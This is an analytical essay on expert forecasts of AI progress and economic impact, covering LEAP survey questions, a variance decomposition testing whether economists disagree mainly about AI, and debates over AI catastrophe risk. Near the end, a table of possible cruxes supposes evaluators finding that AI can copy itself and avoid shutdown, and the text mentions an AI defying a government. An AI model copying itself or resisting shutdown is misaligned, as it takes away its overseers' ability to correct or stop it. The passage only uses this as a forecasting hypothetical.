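The most quoted result of the first wave came from a question about three scenarios for AI capabilities at the end of 2030. In the "slow" scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. In the "moderate" scenario, it can do almost all such jobs that take up to five days, and robots can do simple chores in any American home. In the "rapid" scenario, no freelance programmer can outperform AI, which can also run companies, write prize-winning novels and do years of research in months or less.

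The Forecasting Research Institute reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario and a 28% chance of the slow one. But it had asked the experts what percentage of LEAP panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for AI progress, not how likely each scenario was. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, a post by Yarrow Bouchard (2025), compares this with an election forecast, where expecting Joe Biden to get 55% of the vote is different from giving him a 55% chance of winning.

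titotal, another writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, worked out how far apart the two numbers could be. Suppose a panellist sees a 23% chance of rapid progress. If it happens, this person expects 90% of the panel to recognise it. If it doesn't happen, 20% will choose "rapid" anyway. The expected share of votes for "rapid" is then

0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36.1%

LEAP scores forecasts of this type by squared error, so the answer with the lowest expected penalty is the mean, here about 36%. If LEAP used the absolute size of the error instead, the best answer would be the median, which is 20% because there is a 77% chance that the share will be 20%. The table shows the expected penalty for three answers.

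| Answer given | Expected squared error | Expected absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (best for absolute error) | 1,127 | 16.1 |
| 23% (the person's real probability of rapid progress) | 1,039 | 17.7 |
| 36.1% (best for squared error) | 868 | 24.8 |

Under either rule, honestly reporting one's own probability is not the best answer. Conversely, a panellist who had these expectations of the panel and correctly answered 23% would think rapid progress had only about a 4% chance. The best answer is sure to match the panellist's own probability only if the panellist expects the whole panel to vote and to get it right.

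Probably few panellists did this calculation. The question ran to more than three pages, most of it describing the scenarios, and a superforecaster on the panel admitted misreading it. titotal thinks many others gave their own probability of each scenario instead. If so, the institute's original description may have been close to what those panellists believed, but nobody knows how many there were.

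Karger, one of LEAP's leaders, defended asking panellists to forecast the panel's vote on which scenario came true. People may still disagree about that in 2030, but a vote gives a definite result for scoring forecasts. Karger added that even a panellist who would call progress rapid whatever happened could still give a useful forecast of what his colleagues will say. titotal accepted that some questions need a definite result, but replied that a single number cannot separate a panellist's view of AI from his view of the panel. An answer of 50% could come from someone who sees an even chance of rapid progress and trusts the panel completely, or from someone who thinks the panel will choose at random. titotal would ask panellists for their own probabilities first and for a forecast of the vote separately, which seems the better design if panellists have time for both.

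By early December 2025 the institute had corrected its paper. In the corrected version, the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. The institute made the same change in its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*. Karger thought the mistake had no large effect on the paper's five main findings, and titotal agreed that it didn't invalidate the rest. The even split between uncertainty and disagreement doesn't depend on this question.

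Bouchard's original objection was that even the slow scenario, the lowest on offer, assumed too much progress. It included robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes, and AI that could write songs as good as a major label's. Bouchard called this "either nearly AGI or AGI outright" and suspected anchoring, in which a description that people see first pulls their answers towards it. Someone who learns that all this counts as slow may come to think of larger advances as normal. As evidence, Bouchard later pointed out that users of the forecasting site Metaculus did not expect a reliable general household robot until 2032.

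One of the paper's authors replied that respondents only had to choose the best match, so a world with less progress than the slow scenario would still count as slow. More scenarios would have made a long question longer, and other LEAP questions covered a wider range of outcomes. Some panellists had complained that the slow scenario had already arrived. The reply addresses the logic of the question, but a scale can still anchor people when it technically has room for their view. Only a split-sample test, with a lower minimum level of progress in one version, could show whether this happened, and the institute had used a single version. At least the programming part of the slow scenario no longer looks like a high minimum, because by late 2026 leading models often finished software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more.

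### What changed by the spring of 2026

Wave 8, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, repeated a question from the first wave, about nine months earlier. The question uses the Technological Richter Scale, which the forecaster Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their effect on society. LEAP uses levels 5 to 10, and each level represents a far larger impact than the one below. Panellists divide 100% among the levels according to the impact they expect AI to have had by the end of 2040. The averages below come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

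| Level | Comparable technologies or events | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or lower | Credit cards, social media (level 7); the video recorder (level 6) | 30% | 34.5% |
| 8, "technology of the century" | Electricity, cars | 35% | 34% |
| 9, "technology of the millennium" | Agriculture, the wheel | 24% | 23% |
| 10, "epoch-defining" | The rise of humans | 11% | 8.5% |

In 2025 the experts gave 63% to level 8 or above and 32% to level 9 or above. Those figures are now 70% and 35%.

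Of the original 399 experts and superforecasters, 264 took part both times, and their answers are more informative. In this group, the average level that experts expected rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89. The share of experts who thought level 8 the most likely rose from 38% to 53%, and the superforecasters' most common choice rose from level 7 to level 8.

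Individual forecasts changed more than these averages did. 74% of participants stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, 15% went up by more than one level, and 11% went down by more than one. That is a lot of movement for nine months, since each level is a different order of historical importance, and much of it cancelled out in the averages. Some people may have drawn opposite lessons from the same news, while others may have had no firm view and answered somewhat differently the second time. These explanations are hard to tell apart without repeating the question after a week or two, when little could have changed.

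The scale also combines several uncertainties. A panellist might choose level 7 because they expect AI to stall, firms to adopt it slowly, or widespread use to change little. The scale measures only the size of the effect, so a catastrophe and a golden age could both count as level 10. The institute asked separately whether AI would be good for the United States.

The same wave included a question about AGI, strictly defined as a system that is on sale and outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system may cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. Because the definition covers only non-physical tasks, robotics, the limitation panellists had agreed on most in 2025, has little bearing on the answer.

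The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panellists would agree that such a system existed. Unlike the shares in the scenario question, this figure is a probability, but it is the probability of a vote rather than of the system existing. Assuming the vote does go that way, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it would happen by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median year of 2047.

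These dates apply only if it happens this century. Multiplying their probabilities by the 80% gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, with the chance reaching 50% in the late 2050s. This is approximate because it treats the medians as one person's forecasts. The 26 years between 2039 and 2065 show how unsure a typical expert is.

Panellists expected progress in software much sooner. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete by how long they would take a human expert. The median expert expected a model to succeed on 80% of eight-hour software tasks by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. So experts seem to expect about twenty years between AI that can reliably do a day's work in software and AI that outperforms strong professionals in every office occupation. Much of their uncertainty about AGI is probably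 about what has to happen in those years.

Wave 8 also asked which factors would enable or block AGI by 2040. No other LEAP question comes closer to asking directly what the uncertainty is about, but the institute's summary of the wave leaves out the answers. Earlier waves approached the subject in two parts. In the first, panellists described the main weaknesses of AI systems in their own words, and the institute condensed the answers into seven:

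- inaccurate or invented information
- shallow reasoning outside mathematics and programming
- no long-term memory
- limited ability to generalise
- limited ability to monitor their own thinking and keep learning
- difficulty with the physical world
- poor cooperation between systems

In the second wave they did the same for barriers to adoption. They listed unreliability, restrictive regulation, cost, poor data, the difficulty of fitting AI into existing systems, too few uses, users' lack of knowledge, and social and cultural disruption. Unreliability is on both lists, so better evidence about it would inform forecasts of both capability and adoption. The lists do not show which item matters most.

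### Forecasts for slow and rapid worlds

The next two waves asked for forecasts conditional on slow or rapid AI progress by 2030. Wave 9 ran from 19 May to 10 June and covered harms. The Forecasting Research Institute reported its results in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). Wave 10 ran from 16 June to 7 July and covered benefits, with results in the institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*.

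| Median expert forecast | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| Chance by 2100 of an AI-related catastrophe in which over 10% of humanity dies within five years | 2% | 10% |
| Losses from cybercrime reported to the FBI in 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |
| Deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 | 1.65 million | 500,000 |
| US life expectancy in 2100 | 85 years | 95 years |

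In these forecasts, both a catastrophe and large gains in health are more likely if AI progress is rapid. This fits the mixture of hope and fear in ESPAI and suggests the pace of progress explains some of both. But pace may not be the cause, since a world with rapid progress might also differ in other ways, such as how governments behave.

Doubt about the pace of AI progress explains only part of experts' doubt about catastrophe. Even if they knew that progress would be rapid, they would still be unsure whether 10% of humanity would die. Optimists and pessimists both wrote that faster progress leaves less time to adapt, but they disagreed about whether a smaller disaster would come first and lead governments to impose protections.

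How much an expert would learn about this risk from the pace of AI progress depends on how likely that expert thinks rapid progress is. Suppose an expert accepts the 2% and 10% figures and, for simplicity, considers only the slow and rapid scenarios. If they give rapid progress a 23% chance, finding out which scenario is true would move their estimate of the risk by 2.8 percentage points on average. If they give it a 4% chance, the average movement would be about 0.6 points. Because the scenario question was faulty, the 2025 answers are compatible with either probability.

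The pace of AI progress made little difference to some forecasts. The median expert thought rapid progress would raise annual growth in advanced economies to 5% in 2050, from about 2% in recent decades, but would leave growth in developing economies close to 6%, about their average in the 2000s. Some panellists feared that AI and robots would move manufacturing back to rich countries and close off the usual route out of poverty. Average life satisfaction worldwide was 5.44 on a ten-point scale in 2025, and most groups' median forecasts for 2040 were between 5.5 and 5.6 in every scenario. Panellists pointed out that neither the 2008 financial crisis nor the COVID-19 pandemic had changed it much.

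## Separating doubt about AI from doubt about its effects

Karger and colleagues quote the economist Tom Cunningham, who wrote in 2025 that when people forecast AI's economic effects, "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." On this view, forecasters differ mainly over how fast AI capabilities will advance, and much less over how quickly firms will adopt AI or how well its output can replace human work. If so, tests of new AI systems should settle much of the argument about growth and jobs.

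Karger's team tested the claim and reached nearly the opposite conclusion.

### The growth estimates behind the claim

*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) collects fourteen estimates of AI's effect on annual economic growth, published between March 2023 and September 2025. They range from 0.07 to 30 extra percentage points.

The lowest estimate comes from the Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu, who assumed that AI could affect 20% of the tasks in the US economy, that firms would find it profitable to automate 23% of those within ten years, and that each automated task would cost 27% less in labour. On these assumptions, AI changes 4.6% of all tasks and raises productivity by at most 0.71% over the decade. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh assumed that AI would be able to do all work within twenty years, and obtained growth of about 18% a year.

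Most of the gap between these two results comes from different assumptions about what AI can do. Even if firms automated every task that Acemoglu thought AI could affect, the gain would be only about 3% over ten years. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* also begins its comparison of Acemoglu and Korinek with the kinds of work AI can do.

But Korinek and Suh were working out what would follow from full automation, not predicting that it would happen. The 30-point estimate comes from a model by the research group Epoch AI, and the model's lead author does not expect such growth in the United States over the next ten years. The range of these estimates is therefore poor evidence of what economists believe.

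Some of the estimates also differ widely even though they assume similar AI. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used Acemoglu's formula but interpreted the research on each of its components differently. Their median estimate was an extra 0.68 percentage points of productivity growth a year, almost ten times Acemoglu's. And some economists expect fast progress in AI but little extra growth. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) describes an article by the growth economist Charles Jones, who thinks AI will probably be the most transformative technology of the modern era but expects it to add only modestly to growth in the medium term.

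*The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI* (Cunningham, 2025), written after an AI conference in October 2025, listed five things the field needed, including more forecasts of economic impacts. Karger's team began collecting such forecasts the same month.

### What the respondents forecast

The survey ran until February 2026. Of the 69 economists, 43 worked on growth and technology, 24 worked on AI, and two came from a list of especially well-known economists. Of the 52 AI experts, 27 came from AI companies and 25 were policy researchers. The survey also included 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public.

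All respondents read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030, nearly identical to LEAP's. A capability counted only if an AI system could deliver it as cheaply and reliably as people do. The descriptions did not cover adoption, and the team reminded respondents that regulation, social norms or integration work could delay the use of existing AI.

On average, the economists gave slow progress a 38.6% chance, moderate progress 47.4% and rapid progress 14.0%. Strictly, these are the chances that a panel of experts would pick each scenario, so they share some of the problems of LEAP's question about a vote. Respondents then forecast the economy, first without assuming any scenario and then under each one. The table shows median forecasts for 2050. Those in the "rapid" columns are conditional on rapid progress by 2030.

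| | Latest figure | Economists, outright | Economists, if rapid | AI experts, if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual growth of gross domestic product (GDP), five-year average | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 5.3% |
| Labour-force participation (share of people aged 16 and over who have or seek work) | 62.6% | 58.3% | 55.0% | 54.0% |
| Share of wealth held by the richest 10% of households | 71.2% | 75.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
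| Workers' share of economic output | 55.5% | 50.0% | 45.0% | 40.0% |
| Median household income, after inflation | $80,610 | $93,175 | $100,000 | $95,000 |

These are large changes, but each has a precedent. Growth in the rapid scenario would be somewhat below the average for 1951 to 1973, and the richest tenth last held 80% of American wealth in 1939. No group's median was close to the 30% growth that some writers on AI discuss.

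Although the economists gave moderate or rapid progress a combined chance of 61%, their unconditional forecast of 2.5% growth is close to the current rate. But an ageing population should slow growth, and the forecast is about a percentage point above two official long-run projections for the late 2040s, 1.3% and 1.6%.

In the written reasons that Karger and colleagues summarise, economists most often attributed the modest effect to slow and uneven adoption. Electricity, cars and personal computers all took decades to raise productivity measurably. Others pointed to trade wars, falling immigration, or the years it takes to build power plants and data centres. Respondents with the highest growth forecasts tended to expect AI to bring scientific breakthroughs large enough to outweigh these obstacles, and a few doubted that American GDP would still mean much after such changes.

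The public's median forecasts for growth and participation were close to the economists', but 57.1% of the public supported a federal job guarantee, compared with 13.7% of economists. Economists preferred retraining for displaced workers, which 71.8% supported. The two groups' economic expectations are too similar to explain this gap, so they must disagree about what such policies would do or about what governments ought to do.

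### Splitting the spread into four parts

LEAP's researchers divided the variance of forecasts into two parts, each expert's own uncertainty and disagreement between experts. Karger's team also divided it by scenario, which gives four parts. They proceeded as follows:

1. Fit a curve to each person's numbers. Respondents gave a median, a low and a high forecast, both outright and for the rapid scenario. For growth the team fitted a normal distribution, or bell curve, and for the other outcomes the same kinds of curve that LEAP used.
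2. Work out what each person must expect if progress is not rapid. Respondents gave only a median for the slow and moderate scenarios, so the team merged these two and inferred the curve from the other answers. If p is a person's probability of rapid progress, then mean if not rapid = (overall mean − p × mean if rapid) ÷ (1 − p). Someone who expects 2.5% growth overall and 3.3% if progress is rapid, and who gives rapid progress a 14% chance, must expect about 2.4% otherwise. A similar equation gives the variance.
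3. Pool the curves. Within each scenario, people who think that scenario more likely count for more.
4. Apply the law of total variance twice, first to separate the scenarios and then to separate the people.

The result is

V(Y) = E[V(Y | R, I)] + E[V(E[Y | R, I] | R)] + E[V(E[Y | R] | I)] + V(E[E[Y | R] | I])

Here Y is the growth rate, I is a forecaster picked at random, and R records whether progress is rapid. V means variance, E means average, and the vertical bar means "given". In order, the four terms measure:

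- each person's own uncertainty once the scenario is known
- disagreement between people once the scenario is known
- each person's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen
- disagreement between people about which scenario will happen

Karger and colleagues illustrate the method with two imaginary forecasters of growth in 2030.

| | Chance of rapid progress | Growth if rapid | Growth otherwise |
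|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 40% | 8.0%, standard deviation 0.9 | 2.0%, standard deviation 0.6 |
| Forecaster B | 10% | 6.0%, standard deviation 0.9 | 2.4%, standard deviation 0.6 |

The pooled chance of rapid progress is 25%. Forecaster A thinks rapid progress is four times as likely as B does, so A's forecast gets 80% of the weight in the rapid scenario, and the pooled mean is 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 6 = 7.6%. In the other scenario, A's forecast gets 40% of the weight, and the pooled mean is 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 2.4 = 2.24%. The gap between the two means is 5.36 points, and its square is 28.7.

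| Part | Calculation | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own uncertainty, scenario known | 0.25 × 0.9² + 0.75 × 0.6² | 0.47 | 7.8% |
| Disagreement, scenario known | 0.25 × (0.8 × 0.2 × 2²) + 0.75 × (0.4 × 0.6 × 0.4²) | 0.19 | 3.1% |
| Own uncertainty about the scenario | 28.7 × the average of 0.4 × 0.6 and 0.1 × 0.9 | 4.74 | 78% |
| Disagreement about the scenario | 28.7 × 0.15², since each probability is 15 points from the average | 0.65 | 11% |
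| Total | | 6.05 | 100% |

Cunningham would be right about these two people. They disagree much more about which scenario will happen (11%) than about growth within each scenario (3.1%), so the method can support the claim. But most of the spread comes from each forecaster's own uncertainty about whether AI progress will be rapid, not from disagreement between them.

### What the economists disagreed about

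The real economists' forecasts split very differently.

| Economists' forecast | Own uncertainty, scenario known | Disagreement, scenario known | Own uncertainty about the scenario | Disagreement about the scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth, 2030 | 78.7% | 16.1% | 4.9% | 0.3% |
| GDP growth, 2050 | 75.3% | 19.4% | 5.0% | 0.3% |
| Labour-force participation, 2030 | 85.2% | 11.6% | 3.0% | 0.2% |
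| Labour-force participation, 2050 | 56.7% | 39.7% | 3.5% | 0.2% |
| Wealth of the richest 10%, 2050 | 79.0% | 19.0% | 1.8% | 0.1% |

Forecasts of growth in 2030 differ mainly because people disagree about how much growth a given AI scenario would bring. Disagreement about which scenario will occur contributes very little by comparison. Karger and colleagues therefore reject Cunningham's claim. They found the same pattern among AI experts, superforecasters and the public.

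A Twitter thread announcing the study, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026), described this result less accurately. It put 5.2% of the variance between scenarios and called that share "attributable to disagreement about AI capabilities themselves". Nearly all of that 5.2% is individual economists' own uncertainty about which scenario will happen, and disagreement accounts for only 0.3%. The error understates the case against Cunningham. It could also lead readers to treat the other 95% as disagreement about economics, when most of it is each economist's own uncertainty, which would remain even if they all agreed.

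Economists disagree about AI progress. A quarter of them gave the slow scenario a chance of 16.8% or less, and another quarter gave it 60% or more. This disagreement contributes little to the spread in growth forecasts because economists think which scenario occurs makes little difference to growth. Their pooled growth forecast for 2030 is only about one percentage point higher if progress is rapid than if it isn't, while forecasts typically differ from their average by 1.4 points even when progress is not rapid. Even if 14% of economists had been certain of rapid progress and the rest certain that it would not happen, disagreement about the scenario would have made up only about 5% of the variance in forecasts, given the same gap in growth.

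Two other comparisons support this reading. Economists who gave the rapid scenario an above-average chance had only slightly higher growth forecasts than those who gave it a below-average chance, and the two groups' forecasts overlapped heavily. In February 2026, LEAP gave its own panel a shorter version of the survey. The median economist on that panel gave the rapid scenario a 20% chance, compared with 10% in Karger's sample, but the median forecast for growth to 2030 was 2.5% in both.

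For Cunningham to be right, the gap between scenarios would have to be much larger. Disagreement about the scenario grows with the square of this gap, so if nothing else changed, the gap would have to be about seven times as large for that disagreement to match the 16.1%. Growth in the rapid scenario would then be nearly 10% a year. Some people do expect that, and their disagreement with a typical economist may well be about how fast AI will advance, but few of them were among the 69 economists.

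### Work in 2050

Economists' disagreement about labour force participation grows faster between the 2030 and 2050 forecasts than their own uncertainty does. Disagreement roughly triples, from a standard deviation of 1.4 percentage points to 4.2, while their own uncertainty once the scenario is known rises from about 3.7 points to about 5.1. Among the AI experts, disagreement makes up 61.7% of the variance in the 2050 participation forecasts, far more than their own uncertainty.

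More research on AI and employment may not be enough to narrow a gap like this, because many respondents seem fairly sure of incompatible answers. Knowing the reasons behind those answers would help. When economists explained their forecasts of labour force participation in writing, they mostly cited jobs lost to AI, workers moving to new jobs, an ageing population and past levels of participation. The median economist expects participation of 59.2% in 2050 even if AI progress is slow, and 55.0% if it is rapid, a difference of more than ten million people.

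In the rapid scenario, the median economist's 80% range for labour force participation in 2050 runs from 45.5% to 61%. Tens of millions of people would have left the labour force at the low end, while participation at the high end would be only slightly below today's level.

### Is it really disagreement about AI's effects?

Once the scenario is fixed, the calculation groups together everything else economists disagree about, whether or not it concerns AI. Two economists might expect identical effects from AI and still differ by half a percentage point in their growth forecasts because one fears a trade war.

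In the scenario where AI progress is slow, the middle half of economists' best guesses for growth to 2030 runs from 1.5% to 2.2%, a range of 0.7 points. Little of that disagreement can be about AI. The range widens to 1.6 points if progress is rapid, so economists do disagree considerably about what very capable AI would do. But they consider rapid progress unlikely, and it accounts for only about a third of the 16.1%. The rest comes from the scenarios with slow or moderate progress. The study's abstract attributes the disagreement mainly to "the economic effects of highly capable AI systems", which is a stronger claim than these figures support.

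Merging the slow and moderate scenarios creates a related problem. The two scenarios assume very different AI, so economists who disagree about which is more likely are disagreeing about AI, but the calculation counts this as disagreement about effects. The error seems small for growth in 2030. The median forecasts for slow and moderate progress differ by only 0.6 points, and a rough calculation suggests that separating the scenarios would move about 1% of the total variance to disagreement about AI, which is several times the published 0.3% but far below 16%.

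People may also have read the same description differently. Each scenario combines research, programming, creative work, independent action and robotics, so someone who chose "rapid" could have imagined highly capable software but less capable robots. Karger and colleagues accept that this would weaken their case against Cunningham. They think the effect was limited, because respondents who departed from the descriptions usually did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress in thinking tasks and slower progress in robotics.

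### Answers left out and answers cut short

Some respondents gave forecasts that were mathematically inconsistent. For example, someone might give rapid progress a 40% chance and have a standard deviation of three points for growth in that scenario, but only one point for growth overall. The rapid scenario alone would contribute at least 0.4 × 3² = 3.6 to the overall variance, which should be 1. No forecast for the other scenarios could bring the total down to 1, so Karger's team excluded such answers from the calculation. They excluded between 11% and 21% of economists' answers, depending on the question, and a larger share of the public's.

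People are most likely to give these impossible answers if they think rapid AI progress is fairly likely but are very unsure what it would bring. Excluding the answers may therefore remove some of the people whose forecasts depend most on AI progress. The answers could also be sensible and the fitted curve wrong, because a bell curve cannot represent the views of someone who expects either ordinary or explosive growth.

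The team also capped growth at 10% a year when they calculated the variance, so that a few extreme forecasts would not dominate it. The cap has little effect on a typical economist's forecast, but the top tenth of the AI experts' pooled forecasts reached it, and some experts expected much more. A forecast of 30% growth therefore counts the same as one of 10%. The cap narrows both the gap between scenarios and the disagreement within them, so it is hard to say which way it biases the comparison. Either way, it obscures the views of the forecasters for whom Cunningham's claim is most likely to hold.

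### What respondents saw on the screen

Respondents saw a chart of past data next to each economic question. Karger and colleagues suggest that these charts may have anchored respondents to the past. If the charts lowered growth forecasts for the rapid scenario, the forecasts would understate how much respondents would otherwise have expected that scenario to matter.

The question about scenarios also gave respondents an anchor, the average answers from LEAP's first wave. This may have drawn their probabilities together and reduced the measured disagreement about AI. It matters less than the chart, because even extreme disagreement about the scenario would have contributed only about 5% of the variance if the gap in growth had stayed at one point. A split-sample test in which half the respondents saw no chart would show how much the past data affected their answers.

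### Who answered

The sample is small for a calculation with this many steps, and it underrepresents senior economists. People with more than twenty years' experience made up 57% of the economists on the team's list but only 26% of those who took part. To compensate, the team gave more weight to senior and North American economists. For the rapid scenario in 2050, this lowered the median forecast from 4.0% to 3.5% for growth and from 58% to 55% for participation. The team describe such changes as well within respondents' uncertainty, but the three-point drop in participation is almost as large as the difference between the outright and rapid forecasts.

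Low response is a greater problem among AI company staff. Bayesian Investor, a superforecaster who took part in the survey, reports in *FRI's Forecast of AI Impacts* (2026) that the team listed about 2,200 people in the industry and only 30 completed the questionnaire. Bayesian Investor suggests that those who expected the least impact from AI may have been the most willing to spend a day away from work. Nobody has tested this guess, but it would help explain why the AI experts' forecasts were so much lower than those some AI company leaders have made publicly.

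Karger and colleagues concede a similar problem with the scenarios. Someone who expects AI in 2030 to go far beyond the rapid scenario has to choose that scenario, and so does someone who expects AI barely to reach it. Any difference between their growth forecasts then looks like disagreement about economics, even if it comes from their different expectations about AI.

### A dispute about the years after 2030

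Cunningham does not appear to have published a reply to the study. The most detailed criticism comes from Bayesian Investor, a superforecaster whose own forecasts illustrate the problem. In LEAP's version of the survey, Bayesian Investor gave rapid progress a 49% chance and predicted that the American economy would grow 32% a year from 2030 to 2050. The median superforecaster in Karger's study expected 2.5% for the late 2040s.

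In the post's forecast, machines would replace most human labour in the 2030s whether AI progress by 2030 was moderate or rapid, with only a couple of years' difference between the two scenarios. Knowing which scenario occurred would therefore hardly change the author's forecast for 2050. Karger's method would class nearly all of the author's disagreement with the others as disagreement about economic effects, although much of it concerns what AI will be able to do after 2030.

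The scenarios describe AI capabilities only at the end of 2030. Two economists who agree about capabilities at that date can still expect quite different AI in 2050, and the calculation cannot separate this difference from a disagreement about wages or adoption. This could partly explain why economists disagree more about participation in 2050 than in 2030.

The post also expresses doubt that capability can be separated from adoption over such a long period. Economists expect slow adoption because existing firms take time to reorganise. If AI could found and run new companies, adoption might not have to wait for existing ones, so a person's view of how quickly AI will spread partly depends on how capable they think it will be. The objection is reasonable, though building power plants and changing regulations would still take time.

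A low growth forecast for a fixed period may come from someone who expects AI to have a large effect slightly earlier. One economist explained that if industries adopted AI mostly between 2040 and 2045, growth from 2045 to 2050 could be much lower than if they adopted it five years later.

The case against Cunningham is much stronger for 2030. Few years separate the scenarios from the outcome, and even the post's author finds it plausible that most of their disagreement with other respondents about 2030 is over how fast AI will spread. A fair test for 2050 would have to describe AI's capabilities in the 2040s as well and ask for growth forecasts under each description. It would also need many more respondents who expect growth above 10%.

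## Debates and question trees that look for the decisive questions

Economists who assume the same AI progress usually differ by a percentage point or two in their growth forecasts, but estimates of the risk of an AI catastrophe can differ by a factor of more than 100, even among people who have studied it. It is hard to explain a gap that wide with a questionnaire, so the Forecasting Research Institute has brought people from both sides together for weeks or months at a time and asked what would change their minds.

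### A tournament that changed few minds

The institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, of whom 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics or existential risk in general. They estimated the chances of catastrophe and extinction by 2100 and answered dozens of questions about nearer events. Participants first worked alone, then in separate teams of experts and superforecasters, and then in mixed teams. In the last stage each team read another team's forecasts and reasoning. Participants could earn bonuses for writing persuasive explanations and predicting other people's forecasts accurately.

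| Median forecast for 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | 12% | 2.13% |
| AI causes human extinction (fewer than 5,000 survivors) | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |

In *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the institute reported that the groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war. Few people changed their minds, even among the most active.

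Different expectations of near-term progress explain little of the gap. The participants most and least worried about AI gave similar answers to 45 questions about shorter-term events. For example, the experts expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030 and the superforecasters in 2035 (AI systems reached that standard in 2025). People who saw a high risk from AI also tended to see high risks from pandemics and nuclear weapons, so they were probably influenced by their general outlook as well as their beliefs about AI.

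Some participants who commented on the announcement blamed the format. One doubted that written comment threads suited such complex subjects and had wanted to set up calls. Another often waited more than a week for feedback from teammates who were "mostly anonymous usernames". About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The two groups also had different social circles, since 42% of the experts but only 9% of the superforecasters had attended an effective altruism meetup. The answer format may also have mattered, because members of the public gave far lower risk estimates when the team asked for odds instead of percentages.

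### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with fewer people and much more contact between them. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes how 11 sceptics and 11 people worried about AI spent eight weeks on the question of whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. The study later appeared in *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025).

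The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The worried group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalists recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by other people in effective altruism. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

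The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. GPT-4 had just come out, and AI risk was suddenly in the news. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to how governments and the public were responding to AI, not to anything the sceptics had said.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the main reason the two groups stayed so far apart. At the end, each participant listed the best arguments on both sides, and the groups' lists were much the same. Both, for instance, gave the difficulty of killing everyone as a reason for low risk and the difficulty of alignment as a reason for high risk. Rosenberg and colleagues accept, though, that a person can summarise an argument without fully understanding it.

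### Questions with answers by 2030

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, nearly all of them events that might happen by 2030. They tested 33 with forecasts that took about ten minutes and another four with forecasts that took about an hour. Participants estimated the probability of each event and the risk of existential catastrophe if it happened. The researchers then calculated the risk implied by each person's forecasts if the event didn't happen. The table gives group medians for six of the events.

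| Event by 2030 | Worried group: chance of event | Worried group: risk if it happens / if not | Sceptics: chance of event | Sceptics: risk if it happens / if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% | 1% / 0.1% |
| Respected alignment researchers change their minds about the risk | 20% | 6% / 32.4% | 3% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| Major powers declare war on each other | 11.5% | 40% / 18.9% | 2% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
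| Superforecasters change their minds about the risk | 30% | 28% / 16.7% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Technologies that could kill everyone come closer | 40% | 25% / 25% | 20% | 0.75% / 0.19% |
| US growth averages over 4% a year from 2023 | 25% | 25% / 25% | 10% | 0.1% / 0.1% |

The groups disagreed sharply about whether some of these events would happen, but their forecasts would have remained far apart even if they had agreed on the events. If evaluators found an AI that could copy itself and avoid shutdown, the worried group's median forecast would be 25% and the sceptics' 1%. This was still one of the best questions for narrowing the gap. For the median pair of one sceptic and one worried participant, the answer should reduce the difference from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5%.

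This is partly arithmetic. Anyone's present forecast must equal the average of the forecasts they might hold after learning the answer, weighted by how likely each answer is. So a sceptic at 0.1% can assign at most a 10% chance to moving to 1%, and can expect to move by no more than about 0.2 percentage points on average, whatever the question. Sceptics should therefore expect nearly all of the narrowing to come from the worried side.

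Rosenberg and colleagues also tested each event alone, so their results don't show how much several events together would change anyone's views. The two groups may have pictured the same event differently. A worried participant who was told that an AI had resisted shutdown might imagine it defying a government, while a sceptic might imagine a laboratory result that only technically met the definition.

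Of the events due by 2030, the most informative for each group was a change of mind among people it trusted, who were alignment researchers for the worried group and superforecasters for the sceptics. That makes sense, because such people would probably have changed their minds for good reasons. But a change of mind doesn't identify those reasons, so it is little help to someone deciding what to measure.

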